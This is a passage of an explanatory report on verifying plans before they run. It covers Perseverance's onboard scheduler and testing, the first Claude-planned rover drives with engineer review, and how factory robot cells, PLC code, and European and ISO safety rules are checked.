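2. Take the one with the highest priority and use the predicted battery charge and other resources to work out when it could run.
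3. Put it at a time that also satisfies its other constraints, and add any heating it needs.
4. Continue with the next activity, without moving any that already have a place.

A scheduler of this kind is called greedy because it never looks ahead or revises a choice. Suppose a panorama and a lower-priority measurement each take an hour and need the same camera. The panorama can start any time from 10:00 to 13:00, but the measurement has to start at 10:00. If the scheduler puts the panorama at 10:00, the measurement no longer fits, though starting the panorama at 11:00 would have left room for both.

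The mission accepted such losses because the rover's processor runs at only 133 megahertz and has other critical work to do. Operators know the order in which the scheduler works, so they could avoid losing a measurement by giving it a higher priority. Losing one also does no damage, because the shorter schedule still has to satisfy every constraint.

The scheduler predicts the battery charge from a timeline of everything that adds or uses energy. The rover uses more energy than it gains whenever it is awake, so it naps during the day. An activity in the middle of a nap requires energy to wake the rover as well as to carry out the activity. For heating, the scheduler divides the day into 10-minute intervals and treats the temperature as constant within each. This leaves far fewer start times to check but causes small errors when the temperature changes quickly.

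### Pulling, pushing and rescheduling

The rover's executive, called the plan controller, can move activities or hand them back to the scheduler:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The rover is idle and the next activity could already start | Pull the activity earlier |
| The previous activity runs long, or the motors are colder than predicted | Push the activity later, and extend the heating if necessary |
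| The delay becomes too long | Veto the activity, so that the scheduler has to find it a new time |

Pulling and pushing take little computation. The scheduler runs again when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, and about once an hour in between. The designers estimated that a run would normally take less than 30 seconds, and at most 60. An activity due to start during a run would be late by the time the new schedule was ready, so the scheduler starts nothing new during a short period called the commit window. The controller handles the activities already due in that window.

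It is hard to predict what the rover will do. Reich and Chien list five things that can change a schedule: how long activities take, whether they succeed, the temperature of the hardware, and the energy and time available. In flight, the scheduler has run between 5 and 55 times per sol (Martian day), with an average of about 16. Even if each of 16 runs had only two possible outcomes, a single sol could unfold in 65,536 different ways.

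The platform check of Panjkovic and colleagues applies to a list of commands with fixed times. JPL did not attempt to check Perseverance's plan files this way. An engineer would have to include the scheduler, controller, heaters and battery in the platform model, and the result would have to hold for every schedule the software might produce that day.

### What JPL established by analysis

The developers proved that the scheduler always finishes by showing that each part of its algorithm works on a limited amount of input. One part of an early design did not fit this argument because it used a root-finding algorithm, which repeats a calculation until the answer is close enough. The developers replaced it with a heating table where the scheduler looks up the answer directly, so this step always ends and takes the same time.

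They also derived a formula for how the scheduler's work grows. Its fastest-growing part simplifies to

*(8 + 128(1 + p)³) n³,*

where n is the number of activities and p is the number of preheats. Doubling the number of activities makes this part eight times as large, and so, very nearly, does going from one preheat to three. The formula explains why the scheduler considers only some of the activities in the plan file at a time.

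In another study, the developers found that the rover could estimate how long each run of the scheduler would take and adjust the commit window to match. This would have saved some time, but they judged that the gain did not justify the extra code and testing, so the rover uses a window of fixed length.

This analysis shows that the rover will get a schedule and roughly how long that will take, but not that the schedule is safe. To find errors in the code, the team used the static analyser CodeSonar and two programs that look for memory errors while the code runs. Parjan and Gaines also mention that Perseverance's software developers use model checking, but Reich and Chien do not list it among the methods used for the planner.

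### Tests on four test beds

Most of the evidence for safety therefore comes from tests. For the first release, the team grouped its tests into 32 verification activities that covered 154 requirements. A table linked each requirement to the tests that provided evidence for it. Engineers reviewed the tests before running them and reviewed the results before counting a requirement as met.

The team had four test beds, listed here from the fastest to the most realistic:

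| Test bed | Planner software | Other flight software | Flight computer | Battery, heating, mechanisms and instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plansim | real | simulated | simulated | simulated |
| Workstation test set | real | real | simulated | simulated |
| Mission system test bed | real | real | real | simulated |
| Vehicle system test bed | real | real | real | real |

Engineers tried out new tests on Plansim and ran most of the official ones on the workstation test set, which runs six to eight times faster than real time. The vehicle system test bed, a rover on Earth nearly identical to Perseverance, is the only one of the four test systems with real heaters and a real battery, so nearly all the tests of heating and energy relied on simulations.

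Heating was the hardest part to test because the planner's heating rules have many special cases. Two activities that use the same motors can share one preheat. When the rover goes to sleep, control of the heaters passes from the main computer to another unit. If something interrupts a preheat, the software cannot determine how far the heat has spread. The engineers set up such cases by feeding the software made-up temperatures, including full daily cycles.

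The first campaign found 57 anomalies, and several of the critical ones involved heating. For each anomaly, the team either changed the software and repeated the test or found a workaround, such as a new rule for the operators. A workaround leaves the fault in the software, so a new rule protects the rover only while the operators follow it.

Perseverance had already worked on Mars for about 500 sols under the old system, so the team had real plans to test the planner with. The team converted plans from sols 100 to 600 and ran them with the planner in control. It then dropped the formal Monte Carlo testing it had intended to do, in which a program draws conditions at random thousands of times. Reich and Chien explain that real plans and data had taken its place, but that random tests would have been critical if the planner had been in control from landing.

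The replayed plans are realistic, but they contain only conditions that the rover had already met. They cover roughly three-quarters of a Martian year (about 669 sols), in terrain that the rover has since left. The Earth Observing-1 team had drawn extreme values at random to get beyond familiar conditions. JPL relied more on tests of single capabilities, because Reich and Chien considered the rover too complex and Mars too variable for tests of whole scenarios to be enough.

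### A test with a failed activity

One such test checked how the planner handles activities that depend on each other. An activity counts as "finished" whether it succeeded or failed. The test plan had five activities:

| Activity | Requirement | Result when A fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | fails |
| B | none | runs |
| C | A succeeded and B finished | drops out of the schedule |
| D | C finished or is not in the schedule | runs |
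| E | D finished or is not in the schedule | runs |

The first schedule contained all the activities. While A was running, the test engineer sent a command that made A fail. C could then no longer meet its requirement, and by the fourth schedule it was gone. D and E stayed in the schedule and ran.

The words "or is not in the schedule" allow D to stay in the schedule if C drops out. If D had simply required C to finish, D would have dropped out too, and one failure could have stopped the rest of the day's work. The longer requirement still keeps the activities in order, because D has to wait for C to finish if C is in the schedule. The engineers chose this structure because the driving team planned to use it on Mars.

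A related test covered an activity that may run if another activity, X, is not in the schedule. The plan contained no X, so the requirement was logically met, but the software treats any requirement about an unknown activity as false. A mistyped name in a plan file therefore blocks an activity instead of letting it run at the wrong time.

These tests show that the software handles the chosen cases correctly. If each of the five activities can succeed, fail or stay out of the schedule, there are at most 243 combinations, and a model checker could go through them all in moments. Rules like these, which don't involve temperatures or battery charge, would be a good place to add formal checks to a test campaign.

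### From the test rover to two years on Mars

The team introduced the planner gradually, first using it to run full operations on the Earth-based rover in July and November 2022, then giving it control of Perseverance for three short trials between May and July 2023. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that more than 150 staff completed over ten hours of training before the switch to the planner in October. Operators had to learn to write constraints instead of start times, and a badly chosen constraint can cause problems even if the software has no bugs.

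The planner's record on Mars has grown as follows, with the last column from Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, the abstract of a later talk:

| | 29 January 2025 | 25 September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | over 400 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 | over 700 |
| Scheduler runs | 6,917 | 10,688 | about 16 per sol |
| Activities carried out | 7,810 | 11,864 | over 12,000 |
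| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | over 20 km |

By September 2025, the mission had never gone back to fixed sequences because of a fault, only for solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact. By February 2025, the tests had produced 59 problem reports and operations on Mars had revealed six more anomalies, so the tests caught about nine-tenths of the planner's known problems before they could occur on Mars.

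When something looks odd, engineers can reconstruct how the rover's scheduler produced the schedule. The rover sends back a summary of each schedule, and a program on Earth reruns the scheduler's code from the same starting conditions to show every step. The rerun reproduces the original steps because the scheduler is an ordinary search program that follows the same steps whenever it gets the same input.

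Experience on Mars also showed that some plan files are brittle: a small delay can make an important activity impossible. For example, if the rover has to start driving by 13:00 and an earlier set of pictures runs long, the controller may push the drive past its deadline. To prevent this, operators give the pictures a cutoff that leaves time for the camera to finish and shut down. Similarly, if the start time of a heated activity can shift by less than 15 minutes, a program on Earth adds a helper activity that begins 20 minutes earlier, which uses extra energy.

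Chien suggests that a model of how long activities might take could warn operators about brittle plans. A controllability check on a temporal network does something similar, and the mission can now choose the check's duration bounds using its records of thousands of activities.

The planner has also made the rover more productive. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that idle time has fallen significantly. Operators can now add optional activities that run only if energy is left over. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, the rover completed 96% of these, which added about 7.7% to its other activities. A paper covered in Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity* (2026) puts the gain in science productivity at more than 10%. The higher figure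 is plausible, since the rover also ends its days with more charge and needs fewer sols just to recharge, which Chien considers more valuable than the optional activities.

### How Claude planned two drives

The On Board Planner schedules the rover's drives but does not choose their routes. Human rover planners normally do that by placing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the first two drives for which an AI model placed the waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later.

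Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives more detail about the method. The JPL engineers used Claude Code, a tool in which Claude can work with files and write programs, and supplied it with data and experience from years of driving. The route then took shape in these steps:

1. Claude examined pictures taken from orbit and data on the slope of the ground, and identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features.
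2. It joined ten-metre segments into a path.
3. It criticised its own route and revised the waypoints.
4. It wrote the drive commands in Rover Markup Language, the language that JPL developed for its earlier Mars rovers.
5. The engineers ran the commands in a simulation and reviewed the route.

Claude's critique of its own route is the weakest of these checks, because Claude can repeat a mistake it made when it first read the pictures. The last step added independent information.

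### What the simulation and the engineers checked

JPL engineers ran the drive commands through a simulation that JPL calls a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of Perseverance. They verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which are values that the rover reports about itself. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and checked the route for hazards. The mission uses the same simulation every day for routes planned by people.

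The number of variables indicates how much of the rover the simulation covers, but not how many ways the drive could go, and neither account gives the number of simulated runs. A model checker, by contrast, covers every behaviour of its model, but that model usually has few variables. The simulation is good at finding a command that the flight software would reject or a turn that would take the rover off its route, but it can find soft sand only if the sand is in its map.

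The engineers' review led the drivers to split the route more precisely than Claude had where it passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Pictures from the rover's own cameras showed the ripples more clearly than the pictures from orbit. JPL writes that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic says that Claude had not seen these ground-level pictures. Giving them to Claude would be an obvious improvement, but it would also make the review less independent of the planner.

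Anthropic reports that the engineers had to make only minor changes. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but JPL sent the routes to Mars, and the rover completed both drives.

### What the rover still decided for itself

Even a route that people have approved leaves much of the driving to the rover. Its navigation software, AutoNav, takes pictures as the rover moves, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and chooses a path to the next waypoint. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, list how far the rover had driven in each mode by 11 December 2025, the day after the second AI-planned drive:

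| Mode | What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around obstacles it detects and around zones that planners have marked as off limits | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Follows the given path but stops at an obstacle | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the given path whatever its cameras show | 23.4% |

JPL's animation of the drive on 10 December shows the rover evaluating several possible paths, so AutoNav was choosing the route between Claude's waypoints. This made the trial safer, because AutoNav could steer around a rock that Claude had missed. But it also means that a safe arrival does not show that Claude's exact line was safe, since AutoNav may have corrected it. JPL has published a map of the planned and actual routes, and comparing the two over many drives would show how often the rover had to deviate.

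AutoNav is better at detecting rocks and slopes than loose sand, which can look like firm ground. The rover detects sand mainly by how much its wheels slip. It compares successive pictures to measure how far it has moved, and stops the drive if the wheels slip too much. In autumn 2024, human planners chose an easy-looking route up a hill, with a slope of 15 to 20 degrees. The ground was so loose that many drives stopped early, even after the team raised the slip limit. The team reached firmer ground partly by driving backwards and across the slope. On another slope, the wheels slipped by more than 94%, and the team gave up on reaching its target.

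Poorly chosen waypoints in sand would therefore most likely stop the rover and delay it by some days. But the rover could also get stuck for good, as its predecessor Spirit did in 2009, so the engineers had good reason to look most closely at the sand ripples.

AutoNav itself needs checking, and its tests do not always go to plan. In August 2025, the mission installed an update with 14 changes to the driving software. Engineers had removed some of the Earth-based rover's motors for an endurance test, so they could not use it to test all the changes in time. The mission installed the update with the untested features switched off and planned to enable each one once it had passed its tests.

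### AI-planned routes since December 2025

A route based on pictures from orbit is useful only if the rover knows where it is on the map. In February 2026, Perseverance began to calculate its own position after a long drive by matching its pictures against an orbital map. The calculation runs on a fast commercial processor whose memory has at least 46 unreliable bits, so the rover repeats it and accepts a position only when two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On the first full run, one attempt failed because of a memory error and the next two gave identical results. Maimone and colleagues expect this to allow kilometre-scale drives from a single plan, which would make it more important to check the whole route in advance.

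The engineers who worked with Claude estimate that it will halve the time needed to plan a route. That would help the mission, because the team that plans and analyses the rover's driving lost 25 people between roughly September 2024 and December 2025 and could replace only 40% of them because of budget cuts. But if the same people also have to review AI-planned routes, long reviews could use up the time saved.

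There is little sign so far that AI-planned routes have become routine. In August, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported that NASA was testing an AI tool to prepare the rover's routes. In October, JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still said that rover planners on Earth chose the waypoints. By then, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres. The two drives of December 2025 made up only 456 metres of that, about 1%, so the evidence that Claude's routes are safe still rests on engineers' checks of each one.

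## How are plans checked before they run in a factory cell?

A factory cell is an area in which robots, conveyors and other machines work on the same parts. People may walk into a cell while its plan is running, so factories use one kind of controller to run the process and another to protect people.

The process usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats a short cycle called a scan. In each scan, it reads its sensors, runs its program once and sets its outputs. If a scan takes 10 milliseconds and a sensor changes just after the PLC has read it, the response can come up to 20 milliseconds later. A conveyor moving at half a metre per second travels 10 millimetres in that time. The PLC can also miss a 4-millisecond signal. A platform model of a cell has to include such delays.

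A PLC's program contains interlocks, which are conditions that block a command until it is safe to run. For example, a press may close only after the robot's gripper has left it. Other interlocks protect people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery requires an interlocked gate to stop the machine when someone opens it, and to keep the machine from starting until the gate is closed. If a person could reach the machine before the danger is over, the gate must also stay locked until the danger has passed.

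These protective functions usually run on a separate safety controller, which can stop the motors whatever the plan commands. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the stop that protects people must by default reach "performance level d", which means an expected rate of less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

### What the safety controller covers

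Because of this separation, nobody has to trust the planner to stop the robots when a gate opens. But the safety controller does not check whether the plan makes sense, and many failures involve no danger to people:

| Problem | What the safety controller does |
|---|---|
| Someone opens the gate | Stops the robots |
| Robot A holds a fixture and waits for a screwdriver, while robot B holds the screwdriver and waits for the fixture | Nothing, because neither robot is moving |
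| A robot loads a machine that already contains a part | Normally nothing, so the parts may be damaged |
| A glued part reaches the press after the glue has set | Nothing, and an earlier safety stop may have caused the delay |
| Someone reaches the robot before it has stopped | Stops the robot, but too late |

How far a light curtain, which detects anyone who crosses it, must stand from a robot can depend on the plan. Suppose the curtain is 1 metre from the nearest point the robot can reach. The system needs 0.1 seconds to react and the robot needs 0.4 seconds to brake. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the robot stops before the person reaches it. If a new plan makes the robot carry two parts at once, braking might take 0.7 seconds. The person would then cover 1.28 metres before the robot stopped, so the curtain would be too close.

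Engineers can prevent this by measuring stopping time and distance with the heaviest load and highest speed that any plan may use, and by enforcing those load and speed limits outside the planner. The first part of the 2025 robot safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) includes a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance, and also covers safety functions that limit both.

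A stop can also make the rest of a plan useless. The start times in a time-triggered plan pass while the cell is stopped, and the executive may no longer know which machine holds which part. Under the EU regulation, releasing an emergency stop must only permit a restart without triggering it, so there is time to work out what to do next.

*Secure Recovery Procedure for Manufacturing Systems using Synchronizing Automata* (2020) uses automata in which some sequence of events leads to the same state from every possible starting state. Such a sequence resembles a conformant plan, since the controller can recover without first finding out what state the cell is in. Supervisory control must still ensure that the sequence avoids collisions.

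### Computing a controller from a rule

Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham introduced supervisory control theory in the 1980s. An engineer describes the machines, called the plant, and the rules they must obey. An algorithm then computes a controller, called the supervisor, that enforces the rules while blocking as little as possible. The supervisor can block controllable events, such as starting a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a machine finishing its work or breaking down.

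Take two machines with a buffer between them that holds one part. Machine 1 puts each finished part into the buffer, and machine 2 takes its parts from there. The rule is that the buffer must never overflow and that machine 2 must never start without a part. The calculation goes like this:

1. List all combinations. Each machine is idle or working and the buffer is empty or full, which makes eight.
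2. Find the events that break the rule. The buffer overflows if machine 1 finishes while it is full, and machine 2 has no part if it starts while the buffer is empty.
3. Block machine 2 from starting while the buffer is empty. This is possible because the start is controllable.
4. Remove the two combinations in which machine 1 is working and the buffer is full. The supervisor cannot stop machine 1 from finishing, so these combinations are already too late.
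5. Block every controllable event that leads to a removed combination. Here, that means machine 1 may not start while the buffer is full.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 if an uncontrollable event still leads from a remaining combination to a removed one. None does in this example.
7. Check that the cell can always return to its starting state, with both machines idle and the buffer empty. All six remaining combinations pass, so the cell cannot deadlock.

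The resulting supervisor lets machine 1 start only when the buffer is empty, and machine 2 only when it is full. A more cautious controller could let only one machine work at a time. If machine 1 takes 20 seconds per part and machine 2 takes 30, that controller would finish a part every 50 seconds. The supervisor lets both machines work at once, so the cell can finish a part every 30 seconds.

The supervisor restricts which actions can run, but a planner still has to choose the actions and their timing. Suppose a plan starts machine 1 at seconds 0, 21 and 42. Machine 2 works on the first part from second 20 to second 50, and the second part fills the buffer at second 41. The supervisor therefore blocks the third start, which prevents an overflow but means the plan cannot be executed as written. Plans are still worth checking in advance because the supervisor protects the machines from a bad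 plan but does not correct it.

*Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) uses a version of this factory in which machines can also break down while working. A second rule gives priority to repairing machine 2 if both are down. If a machine loses its part when it breaks down, there are 18 combinations, and the supervisor allows 12. The paper also studies supervisors that can force events as well as block them.

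Real cells have far more combinations of states. Ten machines with three states each have 59,049, even without buffers. *Secure Recovery Procedure* describes a remedy in which engineers compute a separate supervisor for each rule, covering only part of the plant. Each supervisor leaves the cell a way to finish its work, but together they may block each other, so engineers also have to check them together.

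A supervisor that is correct on one computer can be wrong once engineers split it across several, because the controllers have to exchange messages and messages take time. In *Distributed Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delay* (2012), a robot moves parts from a feeder to a lathe. It is allowed to put a part into a standby buffer only when the lathe's own buffer is full. If the lathe empties its buffer and the message reaches the robot too late, the robot could break this rule by using the standby buffer.

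Both factories are small models for studying the theory, not working production lines. The basic theory has no clocks, so it can express that a component must cool before the next Work step, but not that cooling takes 10 time units. An engineer who needs to specify durations has to use a timed model.

### People who share the cell with a robot

In cells without a fence, the safety system can measure the distance to the nearest person and slow or stop the robot when they get too close. If the robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop, as before, a person walks 0.8 metres in that time. A robot approaching at 1 metre per second moves another 0.1 metres before it reacts and about 0.2 metres while braking, so it must begin to stop when the person is at least 1.1 metres away. At 2 metres per second, with the same braking time, the distance is 1.4 metres. A plan with faster movements can therefore cause more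 stops and take longer overall.

Cesta, Orlandini, Umbrico and colleagues have applied timeline planning, which they also used for spacecraft, to factory cells. In *Optimal task and motion planning and execution for human-robot multi-agent systems* (2023), each worker has a timeline, and each task has an average duration with a margin on either side. The planner treats a person's tasks as uncontrollable because people may refuse a task or quit halfway through.

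Suppose a robot applies glue and a person then adds a lid, which takes between 25 and 55 seconds. The robot has to press the lid down within 90 seconds of applying the glue. If it waits for the person to report that the lid is on and then takes 10 seconds to reach the press, it starts pressing by second 65 at the latest, so the network is dynamically controllable. But if the person walks away, the task has no maximum duration and the guarantee no longer holds. The plan then needs a fallback, such as setting the part aside if the person hasn't reported by second 70.

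A person who stays on the job can also slow the robot down. *Learning Action Duration and Synergy in Task Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) represents this effect with a synergy coefficient for each pair of human and robot tasks. Suppose the robot takes 20 seconds to drive some screws alone. If the coefficient is 1.5 while a person works at the next station, the robot takes 30 seconds on average. If the coefficient is 1 while the person fetches parts, the robot isn't slowed down, so the planner should schedule those two tasks together.

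Such coefficients help account for durations that depend on what else the plan does, which temporal networks ignore. But because they describe averages rather than maximums, they can't support a guarantee. The paper also reports that in earlier studies, plans that allowed for uncertain durations needed less replanning and finished tasks sooner on average.

*Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) describes a task planner, developed in the FOURBYTHREE research project, that coordinates the work of people and robots in manufacturing and allows for uncertainty in how long people take. It does not replace the safety functions, because even a perfectly timed plan can move a robot arm into someone's hand.

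### Searching for ways a person could get hurt

Before a cell may run, engineers have to work out, normally by hand, how it could injure someone. An open cell gives them a lot to consider. *Formal Verification based Risk Assessment for Industrial Human Robot Collaboration* describes an open cell with three stations for assembly, disassembly and inspection. The robot's base and its operators often cross a central aisle, and other workers walk along the aisle because it is part of a larger plant.

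*SAFER-HRC* (Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2016) automates part of this analysis. It adapts a general, modular model to the particular cell. The model is a set of formulas in TRIO, a logic for statements about time. A program called Zot then searches for a run of the model, up to a fixed length, in which a hazard occurs.

A simple rule for the three-station cell might be:

*G not (person_at_2 and arm_at_2 and arm_speed > 250 mm/s)*

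The limit of 250 millimetres per second is the highest "reduced speed" that the ISO standard allows, according to IBF Solutions. A program could find this run:

| Step | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts moving towards station 2 at full speed | Walks along the aisle |
| 2 | Continues towards station 2 | Turns off the aisle at station 2 |
| 3 | Reaches station 2, still at full speed | Is at station 2 |

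The engineer could make the robot slow down whenever a sensor detects someone in the aisle, then repeat the search. The rule may also be too weak. A slow robot arm can still trap a hand against a fixture, which is more dangerous than pushing a person's arm that is free to move away. The ISO standard sets separate limits for these two kinds of contact, so the model should distinguish them too.

*Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics Through Automated Formal Verification* (Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) extends SAFER-HRC to cover the different ways people and robots can carry out a task, so that designers can find hazards early, when moving a station costs little. Another extension covers operators' mistakes, such as reaching in before the robot has finished.

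A search like this can find combinations that a person would overlook, but only among the behaviours and hazards in the model. It would not cover someone climbing over a conveyor unless an engineer had included that in the model. Zot limits the length of the runs, so the search can also miss hazards that arise only in longer ones. The method is still a research tool, and it supports the engineers' own risk assessment rather than replacing it.

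### Can a language model write the controller's code?

Engineers write most PLC programs in the languages of an international standard, IEC 61131-3. These include Structured Text, which looks like ordinary program code, and ladder diagrams, which look like electrical circuits. Here are two lines of Structured Text for the factory with two machines:

```
start_m1 := request_m1 AND m1_idle AND NOT buffer_full;
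start_m2 := request_m2 AND m2_idle AND buffer_full;
```

The code follows the supervisor's two rules. A compiler accepts it, and a model checker can prove that *G (start_m1 → not buffer_full)* holds in every scan. But suppose a conveyor needs half a second to carry each part from machine 1 to the buffer, and machine 2 has broken down:

| Time | What happens | What the PLC does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Machine 1 is idle and the buffer is empty | Starts machine 1 on part A |
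| 20 s | Part A leaves machine 1, and the buffer sensor still reads "empty" | Starts machine 1 on part B |
| 20.5 s | Part A reaches the buffer | Blocks further starts |
| 40 s | Part B leaves machine 1 | Cannot stop it |
| 40.5 s | Part B hits part A | |

The property holds throughout this run because the sensor reads "empty" at each start. The collision involves a part on the conveyor, which appears in neither the program nor the property. The checker needs a model of the conveyor as well as the code to find the collision.

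One correction is to reserve the buffer when machine 1 starts and release it when machine 2 takes the part. This prevents the collision but can cause a deadlock. If machine 1 breaks down and an operator removes its part, nothing reaches machine 2, so the reservation remains and machine 1 never starts again. Checking a second property, that machine 1 eventually gets to start after a repair if the buffer is empty, would reveal this error.

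*ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) reports that the European particle physics laboratory CERN developed PLCverif, a tool for model checking PLC code, and has used it in production since 2019. PLCverif accepts Structured Control Language, the Siemens version of Structured Text, and passes the program to one of several checkers, including nuXmv. Engineers can state requirements by filling in patterns instead of writing temporal logic.

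A newer family of tools, ESBMC-PLC, can use k-induction. This method checks that a property holds for the first k scans, then proves that whenever it has held for k scans in a row, it also holds in the next one. If both steps succeed, the property holds for any number of scans, which a search of limited length cannot show. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) describes its tool as a successor to PLCverif. The tool handles both text and ladder diagrams, and models how timers and counters behave from scan to scan. This matters because a 25-millisecond timer on a PLC with 10-millisecond scans may not take effect until the scan at 30 milliseconds.

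Language models can use the same checkers to correct their own code. *SemaPLC* (2026) describes two earlier systems that did this. LLM4PLC sent compiler and model-checker messages back to the language model, and a user guided the corrections. Agents4PLC (2024) divided the work among several language-model agents and repeatedly checked their code with PLCverif. It also supplied a benchmark of 117 tasks.

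SemaPLC adds an explicit rule for when the work is complete, based on the files the agent has produced and the verdicts on them, so an agent cannot finish simply by announcing success. It was tested on separate tasks and on tasks within an existing project, where new code has to fit what is already there. One of the scores depends on statements about the program's text, which are weaker evidence of correct behaviour than a model checker's verdict.

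*Spec2Control* (2025) generates control logic from requirements written in ordinary language, and its evaluation covers several plants. *Trace2ST* (2026) reconstructs Structured Text from recordings of a PLC's inputs and outputs, and includes a verification step. This could help a factory that has lost its source code. But a recording of normal operation may contain no emergencies or rare faults, so the reconstructed program could leave out the code that handles them.

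All these systems have the same limits as the two-line example. The SemaPLC paper notes that formal verification checks only the specified properties, within the supported model of the program. A cell whose plan changes daily does not need new PLC code each day, so it makes more sense to check the interlocks once, with a model of the machines, and rely on them for every plan.

### What the robot standard requires

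ISO published both parts of its revised robot safety standard, ISO 10218, in February 2025. The first part covers the robot, and the second covers the complete application or cell. In the second part, ISO (2025) counts the task program as part of the robot application, along with the workpieces and other equipment. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because whether people can work beside a robot safely depends on the whole application. A robot that moves cardboard safely may become dangerous if its program changes, for example if the new program has it handle a knife.

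The 2011 edition required the same reliability for all safety-related control functions. The new edition sets a default level for each function, as these examples from IBF Solutions show:

| Safety function | Result | Default performance level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions stop | c |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that the protective devices control stop | d |
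| Reduced speed | The robot moves at no more than 250 mm/s | d |

Designers can choose a different level if a more thorough risk assessment supports it. These levels apply to the safety functions, not to the planner. ISO's summaries of the main changes mention collaborative applications and cybersecurity, but not AI. The standard does not cover robots in space or hazards from the movement of robots on mobile platforms, so an engineer using a robot on a mobile platform in a factory needs other standards too.

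### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It sets requirements for the result and leaves the choice of method to the manufacturer, so it does not require a model checker. Several of its requirements affect software that decides what a robot does:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control logic | Errors must not lead to hazardous situations |
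| Stopping | Stop controls have priority over start controls |
| Self-evolving systems with some autonomy | They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space |
| Changes the machine makes to its own rules or settings | The control system must prevent them where they could be hazardous |
| Software-based safety systems | The manufacturer must make it possible to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year |
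| Communication with operators | Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must explain what it is going to do and why |

For an AI planner, the limit on task and movement space is probably the most useful of these. A manufacturer can enforce it with mechanical stops or a safety function that limits the robot's movement, so it holds even if the planner makes a mistake. The regulation protects people and, where appropriate, animals and property, but leaves the factory to deal with deadlocks that only delay production.

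The European Parliament's summary of the law lists six categories that require assessment by an independent body. Two of them cover self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A camera system that learns to detect people and stops the robot could fall into this group. A planner that only chooses the order of tasks, with a conventional safety controller beneath it, would probably not, because it performs no safety function. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep the planner separate from the safety controller.

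In 2026, the European Union changed how its AI law applies to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will become part of the Machinery Regulation instead of applying through the AI Act. The European Commission has to add them by a separate act, which must apply by 2 August 2028. An official note for the Northern Ireland Assembly, written after the change, confirms that the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements still apply from January 2027.

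CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked to delay the start of the cybersecurity requirements until December 2027, but the 2026 change to the AI law did not include that delay.

On 7 September 2026, the EU listed both parts of the new robot standards as harmonised standards under the old directive, which ends in January. A manufacturer who follows them can therefore presume that a robot meets the directive's requirements on the points they cover.

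A factory that adds an AI planner to an existing cell may have to check whether this is a "substantial modification" under the regulation. The term means a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that calls for certain new protective measures, such as a guard that requires a change to the safety control system. A planner that only reorders tasks within the old limits would probably not qualify. One that makes the robot carry heavier loads could, if the factory then needs another light curtain and has to change the safety controller to use it.

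## What happens when the platform model is wrong?

If the platform model is wrong, a plan can pass every check and still fail, because the checks cover only the behaviours in the model. On Earth Observing-1, one mistaken rule about a voltage reading blocked a planned transmission. Engineers can test the model against the machine beforehand and leave margins for small errors. For larger errors, they need software that detects the mismatch during the run and switches to a safe fallback.

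### Where platform models come from

Some numbers in a platform model are settings, and others are physical quantities. In the motor heater model, the heater is programmed to switch off after 30 minutes, so an engineer can find that number in the design documents or the code. The warm-up time of 40 to 60 minutes depends on the weather, and someone has to measure it.

Measurements rarely include the worst case. Suppose engineers record 50 warm-ups that take between 42 and 57 minutes. Even if conditions stay the same, the next warm-up has about a 4% chance (2 in 51) of falling outside that range, because each of the 51 values is equally likely to be the longest or the shortest. The engineers therefore need wider bounds than they measured, and the 4% estimate doesn't apply on a colder day.

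A program can also learn a whole timed automaton from the machine's behaviour. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) describes two approaches, active and passive learning. In active learning, the program queries a "teacher" about whether the machine can produce a particular sequence of timed events and whether the current model is correct. Engineers can check the first by running the sequence on a test bench, but they can't check the second directly on any machine, so they have to run a large number of tests instead, which may miss a rare behaviour. Passive learning uses existing recordings, but it is computationally hard in general.

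Many of these methods handle only one clock. Newer ones handle several if the automaton is deterministic, meaning that the same timed events always lead to the same state. The rover's heater meets this condition only if a sensor reports when the motors become warm, because otherwise the same commands at the same times can leave the heater in different states.

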